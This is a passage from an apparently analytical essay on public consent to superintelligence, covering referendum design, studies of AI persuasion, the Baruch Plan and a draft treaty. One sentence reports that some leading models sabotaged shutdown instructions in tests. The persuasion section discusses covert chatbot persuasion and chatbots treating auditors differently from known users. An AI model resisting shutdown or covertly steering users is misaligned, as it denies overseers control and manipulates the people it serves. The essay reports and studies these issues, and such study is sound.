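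After a vote, a checker could ask a random sample what the expert panel had concluded and offer four possible answers. A quarter of people who had no idea would guess correctly. If 55% chose the right answer, the share who really knew would be about

(0.55 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 40%

Suppose 70% of voters approved the launch, including 55% of those who knew the risk and 80% of those who didn't. The proposal would have passed only because many voters did not know the risk. That is a good reason to inform people better and hold another vote.

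A quiz should test whether the campaign informed the electorate. It would be wrong to take the vote away from people who fail it, because those who know little about AI face the same risk as everyone else. Such tests can also be abused, as when officials in the American South used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting.

### Persuasion by AI

The companies that want to build superintelligence also make the chatbots that many voters would consult about it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading chatbots with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. The persuaders included debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight paid hours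 to prepare. The best persuaders could win £1,000.

| Persuader | Average shift, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top tenth in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, but people mostly could not tell whether the claims were accurate. In the fourth experiment, AI raised more than three times as much extra money for charity as professional canvassers.

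When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

People in these experiments had agreed to talk with someone trying to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people haven't agreed. They built a chatbot service, let participants get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of a universal basic income whenever the conversation offered an opening. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation.

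Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved support for a basic income by about 1 percentage point, and the true effect might have been zero. On a broader measure of attitudes, the effect was small but statistically significant. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points. The hidden campaign had few chances to work, because the chatbot raised the subject in only 3.4% of conversations and never raised it with 40% of the group. People who had more conversations in which it came up were no more persuaded, probably because a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument.

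This is reassuring about secret campaigns, but less so about a referendum on AI, when many people would raise the subject themselves. Suppose 60% of voters favour a launch, and a third of all voters have one persuasive conversation shortly before polling day. If each conversation had the effect Velez and colleagues measured, support would rise by 7 points to 67%, just enough to pass. The effect would probably be smaller for superintelligence, since Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because views on it were likely to be easy to change. But a vote in 2031 would involve more capable models than either experiment used, and these might be more persuasive.

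It is uncertain how many people would have such a conversation. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. About one in 200 American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 asked for a voting recommendation. A company could raise those numbers by inviting its users to discuss the vote, but the public would notice.

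Developers may make an honest case for their products, but there is a danger that a few of them could decide which arguments everyone hears. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this could happen even if both campaigns had equal access to the best models, because developers choose which positions their models will argue for. Models also differ in how persuasive they are. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) report experiments with 19,145 people in which chatbots were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive.

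A consent rule could require chatbots to argue either side equally well when asked, and to link to the examiners' findings. Banning them from discussing the vote would be simpler but would deprive voters of a useful source of information. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could detect hidden persuasion by sending chatbots the same questions over time and looking for changes in the answers. Because a chatbot may treat a known user differently from an auditor's new account, auditors would also need real conversations that volunteers agree to share.

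The confirmation vote also gives some protection, because most of the effect of one campaign should have worn off after two years. It would give much less if the companies campaigned again.

### One person, one vote

The political scientist David Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, imagines a European referendum in 2029 in which AI-generated mothers, soldiers and factory workers fill online forums and create a false impression of consensus. The measure passes with 58% of the vote. The fake people in this scenario only influence real voters, but in an online vote without identity checks they could also cast votes themselves.

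An open online poll does little to check that consent is real. Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'* describes a poll about AI in which 46% of the 1,787 readers who answered wanted to stop development immediately. Those readers chose to take part, so the result shows little about anyone else's views, and it would show even less if bots had submitted some of the responses.

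Officials running a binding vote have to confirm that each voter is a real, eligible person without revealing how that person voted. Paper ballots do this well, because officials check a name against the roll and the voter then puts an unmarked paper in a box. Online voting is harder to protect, since someone may be watching the voter at home. Estonia reduces that danger by letting people vote online as often as they like and counting only the last vote, or a paper ballot if they cast one, so a person who votes under pressure can change the vote later.

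Strict identity checks can exclude real people, though. The World Bank estimates that about 800 million people have no official proof of identity, roughly half of them children. A worldwide vote would have to let community witnesses vouch for adults without papers, and mark voters' fingers with ink, as India does, to stop people voting twice. World, a commercial alternative, scans people's irises to show that each is a unique human being. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded the company behind World, so it should not certify a vote on whether OpenAI may build superintelligence.

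### Turnout and the freedom to refuse

A high turnout doesn't prove that people took part freely. After a 2002 referendum, Iraqi officials announced that all 11.4 million eligible voters had voted to keep Saddam Hussein in power. A large majority can also mean little if turnout is low. In 2016, 98% of valid votes in a Hungarian referendum supported the government's position on European Union migrant quotas, but opposition parties had encouraged people to stay at home or spoil their ballots. Fewer than half the electorate cast valid votes, so the result did not count.

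If yes votes are required from at least half of all adults, as suggested earlier, opponents gain nothing by boycotting, but the rule doesn't help supporters who couldn't reach a polling station. At 75% turnout, 1.4 billion adults worldwide would not vote, and a checker should survey some of them to find out why. If violence or distance kept people away, officials should repeat the vote in those places before declaring that consent has been refused.

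A vote under an authoritarian government can be meaningful if there is an electoral roll and opponents can campaign and check the count. In 1980, Chile's military government held a plebiscite on a new constitution without an electoral roll and announced that 67% had approved it, which would have met a two-thirds threshold. In 1988 it asked voters to give General Pinochet another eight years as president. This time there was a roll, and opponents had television time, sent observers to polling stations and ran their own count. About 56% voted no, and Pinochet left the presidency in 1990.

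Where nobody can observe the vote, a technique called randomised response can help to show whether people were afraid to refuse. Pollsters ask each person to toss a coin in private and say no if it lands heads, or answer truthfully if it lands tails. A no then reveals nothing about the person who gave it, but the pollsters can still calculate the share *r* who truly refuse:

share saying no = ½ + ½ × *r*

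If 70% say no, then *r* is 40%, which would make an official yes vote of 90% hard to believe. Because of the privacy it provides, the method needs about four times as many respondents as a direct question near a two-thirds threshold. It also works only if people trust the coin.

### Changing one's mind

Total approval can stay the same even when many people change their minds. Suppose 68% of people approve a launch in March and again in July, but 15% have switched from yes to no and another 15% from no to yes. Only 53% approved both times. Two secret ballots can't reveal the switching, so a checker has to interview the same people twice. The Annenberg Public Policy Center did this with 1,241 people in its two surveys on AI in 2026.

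Medical ethics also lets people withdraw consent after a procedure has begun. The Nuremberg Code, for example, gives the subject of an experiment the right to end it. But a patient who changes their mind halfway through an operation still needs the surgeon to close the wound. Withdrawing consent to superintelligence is simple before anyone builds it but impossible once humans can no longer shut it down. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 86% of respondents wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems. Yet according to the institute's report, some leading models have sabotaged shutdown instructions in tests. If developers can't show that a switch will work, they should tell voters that approval may be irrevocable.

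One good reason to allow withdrawal, while it is still possible, is that the facts have changed. If voters approved a risk that most examiners put below one in 10,000, and the panel later raises its estimate to one in 100, the voters never agreed to the new risk. Work should stop automatically until they have voted again.

People may also have changed their minds since the vote. A poll should not be enough to stop a project, because small samples will sometimes fall below the threshold by chance. If support stays at 70% and pollsters interview 1,000 people every month, there is a 23% chance that at least one poll in two years will show support below two thirds. A run of low polls could trigger a new vote instead.

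Developers may object that nobody will invest in a project that voters can cancel. Fixed dates for these votes, and compensation for money spent under a valid approval, would partly address this. While the greatest danger is still ahead, continuing should require the same supermajority as starting. But if the system had run safely for years and hospitals depended on it, shutting it down could kill people, so a lower threshold for keeping it on would be reasonable.

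## Making the rule hold

Suppose the world votes on whether to build superintelligence and refuses. The refusal binds only the governments and companies that have accepted the rule, so any one of the others could still build it and impose the risk on everyone, including those who voted no. This is the unilateralist's curse again, except that the builder would know that most people objected.

Most agreements survive some cheating. If one country exceeds its fishing quota, the stock shrinks a little and the others can retaliate next year. But a ban on superintelligence has to hold everywhere at once. If five actors could build it and each had an independent 90% chance of keeping to the ban, the chance that all five would keep to it is only 59%. To raise that to 90%, each would need about a 98% chance of complying.

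### When stopping helps a less careful rival

Developers usually defend carrying on by arguing that someone worse would take over if they stopped. Anthropic made this argument in 2026 when it dropped a promise to pause dangerous development. According to PC Gamer, it wrote that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

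Let *a* be the chance that a careful developer's launch kills everyone, *b* the chance that a rival's launch does, and *q* the chance that the rival launches if the careful developer stops. Stopping is the more dangerous choice only if

*q* × *b* > *a*

If the careful developer would run a 10% risk and its rival 20%, *q* has to be more than one half for the argument to work. If both would run the same risk, the argument fails, because *q* would have to exceed 1. The formula also favors the developer, since it assumes that launching first keeps the rival from launching. If the rival launches later, the world faces both risks. Staying in the race may also make the rival hurry, which raises *b*.

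Developers have good reason to say that others would continue if they paused. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, they might gain a couple of years. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Dario Amodei similarly writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

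Showing that a rival is much less careful is harder, and every developer has a motive to believe this of its rivals. Even where the argument is valid, it justifies only a refusal to stop alone. If a rule stopped everyone, no worse actor would be left to take over, so a developer who sincerely relies on the argument should campaign for such a rule. The argument also doesn't establish consent, because people might prefer the more careful of two developers without having agreed to either.

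### Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma?

Landemore and Tang describe a race among American companies inside a larger race between the United States and China. Companies and officials cite the Chinese threat when they argue against binding rules at home, so ending the international race would remove the best excuse for the domestic one.

They compare both races to a parable of Jean-Jacques Rousseau's. Hunters can bring down a stag only if every one of them stays in position, but each could leave to catch a hare, which is a small but certain meal. All of them prefer the stag, yet a hunter who stops trusting the others will take the hare. In the AI version, the stag is a pace slow enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

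Many people instead describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The two games can differ in a single number. In this illustration, higher numbers are better:

| What the two sides do | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races while the other holds back | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other |
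| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a side that is certain the other will hold back still gains by racing, because racing is worth 4 and holding back is worth 3. Trust therefore doesn't help, and only a penalty can change the outcome. In the stag hunt, a side with the same certainty would lose by racing, getting 2 instead of 3. If it thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 1 + *p*, so it should hold back when *p* is above one half.

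Fear of being left behind by a hostile power makes a joint slowdown harder. If that outcome is worth −4 instead of 0, *p* has to be above 83%. Two governments can both prefer a joint slowdown and still race because neither is confident enough that the other will slow down.

Which game it is depends largely on how dangerous leaders think superintelligence is. Let *x* be the chance that the racer's own system kills everyone, *W* the value of winning safely and *S* the value of shared restraint, with extinction counted as zero. Racing against a side that holds back is worth less than shared restraint when

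(1 − *x*) × *W* < *S*

A leader who values winning twice as much as sharing will prefer restraint only if they think the risk is above 50%. At a risk of 5%, racing looks better to anyone who values winning even 6% more than sharing.

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that no country would defect if its leaders understood that building superintelligence would be suicide. It concedes that a state might be reckless enough to try if its leaders believed they had a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. The median answer to one of the extinction questions in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was also 5%, so a leader could accept the typical expert's estimate and still want to race. This is a serious problem for reading the situation as a stag hunt.

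Evidence about how each side would behave if it trusted the other would help to tell the games apart:

| Evidence | If it is a stag hunt | If it is a prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Each side opens its own sites in return for access to the other's | Each side wants access but keeps its own sites closed |
| A long lead | The leader uses it to slow down | The leader keeps going at full speed |
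| A rival's verified pause | The other side pauses too | The other side speeds up |
| Private estimates of the risk | Leaders expect that even the winner would probably lose | Leaders expect to win safely |

Public promises are much weaker evidence of a stag hunt. Even in that game, a side that intends to race gets 2 if the other holds back and only 1 if the other races, so it has a reason to promise restraint. In September 2026 Amodei called for a slower pace, Sam Altman agreed within hours, and Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had called on Washington to back an international slowdown. These statements are consistent with a stag hunt, but the chief executives gave up little by making theirs.

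The US and Chinese governments matter more, and the evidence about them is thin. In a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Those steps provide a small part of the assurance that players in a stag hunt need to cooperate. But he also calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because it would delay benefits. Someone with that view may prefer pacing if everyone else paces, but still not want a full pause even if everyone else pauses.

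Landemore and Tang conclude that assurance can replace coercion. But a designer who can't tell which game the players are in should want inspections and penalties, because penalties also work in the prisoner's dilemma. In the illustration, a penalty of more than 1 for racing would make restraint the better choice whatever the other side did.

### The Baruch Plan

Governments have tried something like this before. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American proposal to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic work and license the rest. Once controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

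Under the UN Charter, each of the five great powers could veto any punishment, including its own. Baruch wanted to remove the veto in atomic matters, saying, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He feared that a country seizing one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, leaving too little time for a long debate.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the steps in the opposite order. Countries would destroy their bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect and punish violators under their own laws, and the veto would remain. He objected that Baruch's proposal undermined the great-power unanimity on which the Security Council depended, according to Columbia Journalism School's *1946*.

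The commission endorsed Baruch's proposals at the end of the year by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains that the Soviet Union could still block them in the Security Council. It could do so with the veto that the plan was meant to abolish, and the plan had failed by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and by 1959 it and the United States together had more than 10,000 warheads.

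The veto was probably not the main obstacle, though it attracted most of the argument. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) call it "strategically irrelevant" in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. They cite Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, who pointed out that if one country broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, including by going to war, regardless of any vote in the Security Council.

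The order of the steps did more damage. The plan began with a survey of uranium supplies, including the Soviet Union's, while the Americans kept their bombs. Wallace said that the Soviet Union could bargain only with what the Americans didn't know, its uranium supplies and its scientific progress, and that the plan required it to reveal both at once. The United States could then have abandoned the plan and kept the information. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto".

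A fairer sequence might not have been enough, because inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed Soviet military secrets. Zaidi and Dafoe also find that many American officials expected the US nuclear monopoly to last for years and saw little reason to give it up. They conclude that the negotiations would have failed even if some of the obstacles had been removed.

The postwar negotiations over international control of atomic weapons may have been a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Stalin launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. In October 1946 he told an American journalist that "strict international control was necessary", but the programme continued, so such statements prove little. Forty years later, Gromyko reflected that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his either. The first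 claim suggests a prisoner's dilemma, and the second a stag hunt that failed for lack of trust. If one of the chief negotiators left both explanations open, an outsider will find it hard to tell which game is being played while negotiations are still under way.

Baruch told the commission that its members represented "the peoples of the world". The plan did not propose to ask them.

### A draft agreement to postpone superintelligence

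Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. They wrote a full treaty text to show how governments could carry out the prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence. It limits how much computation developers may use to train a model:

| Size of a training run, in arithmetic operations | Rule |
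|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025, took about four times what the upper limit would allow. Developers could keep using existing models but could give them only limited further training.

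Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Running at full speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the upper limit but only a little over a week to pass the lower one, so small clusters could still break the rules on approval.

The draft also bans research on better training methods, though Scher and colleagues admit that such a ban is "normally a bad idea". They think it is necessary because the computation needed to reach a given ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would need permission for it.

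To check compliance, intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips, officials would interview researchers, and whistleblowers could claim asylum. A country could also request a surprise inspection of a suspected site, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours of an Executive Council approving the request. But the council's first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own soil.

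The draft follows Wallace's reasoning, although it appears to keep the veto Baruch wanted to abolish. Any member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could act without the council's permission, first with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or air strikes. The council would review the action afterwards. Members could act in this way against countries that never joined and those that leave. A country that leaves would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

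The threat of force is most credible against countries that can't hit back. An American strike on a Chinese data centre, or a Chinese strike on an American one, might start a nuclear war. Between these two countries, the agreement would depend mainly on inspection and on each government's own fear of superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their arrangement the world would lose useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, industry and financial markets would suffer, and inspections might leak secrets. They also accept that governments could abuse some of the monitoring powers, and that the arrangement could fail if someone found a way to build AI with few chips. They see no political will for the arrangement at present.

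The two governments on the council, which govern about 22% of the world's people, could together lift the restrictions for everyone. Other members could suggest changes, but the council could ignore them, and the public would have no vote. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until research on aligning AI has years of success behind it and experts agree that its methods work. That resembles the scientific condition in the Statement on Superintelligence, but the amendment procedure has no counterpart to the Statement's other condition, "strong public buy-in". One extra clause could correct this by requiring a worldwide vote before the council relaxes the limits.

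### Where things stand at the end of 2026

No government has adopted anything like this draft. Anthropic has taken a much smaller step by itself. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security around it. Its CEO, Amodei, disclosed the delay on 30 November 2026 (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He said no incident had prompted it, and called six weeks "very substantial" given how close the competitors are.

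Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives an AI Futures Project estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because research continues during the delay and makes up most of the lost time. Lifland says the estimate is probably slightly too low. Amodei can still be right about the burden of the delay, since six weeks can matter a great deal to a company even if they barely change when dangerous capabilities arrive.

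Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build the next one. Lifland estimates that keeping this wait throughout the fastest period of AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei recommends for the whole industry would delay it by about two months.

Lifland and Amodei disagree about whether any of this is enough. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland expects that to take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and therefore considers an international agreement necessary. Lifland thinks the United States should pause research first, partly to show China that it is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Unlike a speech, a pause would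 be a real test of the stag hunt theory, because it would require a sacrifice.

The voluntary White House accord gives no outsider the power to stop a project, but a court could have that power. On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings about the danger to humanity, according to the Claims Journal article "OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development."

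| Measure | Whom it restrains | Who could end it | What say the public has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay | Anthropic | Anthropic | None |
| White House accord | The companies that signed | Any signatory, for itself | None, except that Americans elected the president |
| Lawsuit, if it succeeds | The five defendants | Judges, or lawmakers who change the law | Indirect, through the legislators who wrote the law |

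The lawsuit comes closest to giving outsiders a say, but nobody elected the plaintiffs, and a victory would leave developers in other countries free to continue. In June, OpenAI had argued that "democratic governments" must ultimately set the rules, and a day later Anthropic said that it would be good for the world to have the option of a pause, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Neither position includes asking the people those governments don't represent.

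### Approval for sale

When a rule requires many approvals, each party whose approval is essential can demand something in return. Suppose a launch needs the agreement of three governments and each demands half of the expected gains. The demands add up to more than the total gains, so a safe launch could fail even though all three would have benefited. In other cases, the party seeking approval would meet the demand, and a government would have accepted a danger to its people in exchange for a loan or a trade deal.

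Governments already seem to buy votes at the United Nations. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a developing country rises by 59% on average while it holds a temporary seat on the Security Council. Opponents of a launch could buy votes too. If approval required two thirds of UN members, the 65 least populous, which together have only 76 million people, could block it, and bribing their governments might be cheap compared with what is at stake.

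Secret ballots make votes harder to sell because buyers can't check how people voted. If a majority of each country's citizens also decided its vote in the count of states, as happens in Swiss cantons, its government would have no vote to sell. Governments could still demand payment for joining the treaty. The best protection against this is to publish one set of terms for every country before the vote, and to make the terms slightly worse for those who join late.

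Some demands are fair, however. A poor country that gives up AI-designed medicines for ten years can reasonably ask for help with its hospitals. Paying it under a public formula, whichever way its people vote, would compensate it without buying its approval.

### Emergencies

Any workable rule has to let someone act before a vote. In the draft agreement, the head of the technical body can change the limits on training and research at once if delay would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. But the draft does not require such changes to tighten the limits, and 30 days under looser limits could be long enough to train a dangerous system.

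A consent rule should let officials stop a project in an emergency but never start one, because a later vote could reverse a mistaken stop but not a mistaken launch. This should hold even when launching is proposed as the emergency measure, for instance because a rival is about to finish a reckless system. That is the most persuasive form of the race argument, but an exception for it would let any government that claimed to have alarming intelligence ignore the voters.

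Such intelligence is often wrong. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, until satellite photographs showed that the United States was well ahead. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any year that a rival has a secret project, that intelligence agencies would detect a real one 90% of the time, and that they would raise a false alarm in 5% of the years without one. The share of alarms that are real is then

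(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 27%

A government that launched at every alarm would be wrong nearly three times out of four. The same calculation applies to bombing a suspected data centre. An alarm should therefore trigger an immediate inspection, with sanctions if the suspect refuses. If voters want to allow a launch after a proven violation, they can approve the conditions in advance and name the inspectors who must confirm that those conditions have been met.

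### Who controls the enforcers

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy and former White House adviser, thinks enforcement could be worse than the danger. When the Statement on Superintelligence appeared, he objected that a working policy based on it "would not feel nice to sign". Mowshowitz summarises Ball's position as the view that preventing superintelligence would take a global organisation with essentially unchecked power. Ball also said he would have kept quiet about a plain call never to build superintelligence, but the condition about proving safety troubled him because he could not see how the necessary research would proceed.

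Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, was surprised by that because the condition looked like a compromise meant for people like Ball. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people can declare a shared aim before they have a plan, and asked why the organisation Ball imagined would be worse than doing nothing. Max Tegmark compared the statement to early calls to ban child labour, which came before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that a ban on child labour is far easier to carry out.

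Tegmark's comparison is a good defence of signing a statement but a weaker one of a treaty, which needs the definitions and the inspectors. A treaty's defenders therefore need to answer Ball's worry directly, as Scher and colleagues do. They argue that without an agreement, a private company will probably build superintelligence, and between one and ten people might control it. Inspectors who count chips would have much less power than those people. This argument is persuasive if superintelligence is near and its makers can control it, but someone who doubts either will think a treaty only adds inspectors.

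The danger also depends on what the enforcers may do. Baruch's proposed authority would have had the sole right to research atomic explosives, so that it would always know more than anyone breaking the rules. An equivalent agency for AI would alone be allowed to build the most powerful systems, and whoever captured it would need nothing else to take power. Landemore and Tang reject the idea that the race can end only under a single world power, and the draft agreement spreads the work of checking among national agencies.

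A designer can also divide power among separate bodies. The body that inspects should not be able to approve a launch, the body that counts the votes should not command any force, and none of them should build AI beyond the limit it enforces. Replacing the officials on a fixed schedule and leaving the limits in force until the next vote would be safer than letting the bodies' mandates expire unless voters renew them, because a defector could wait for the expiry date.
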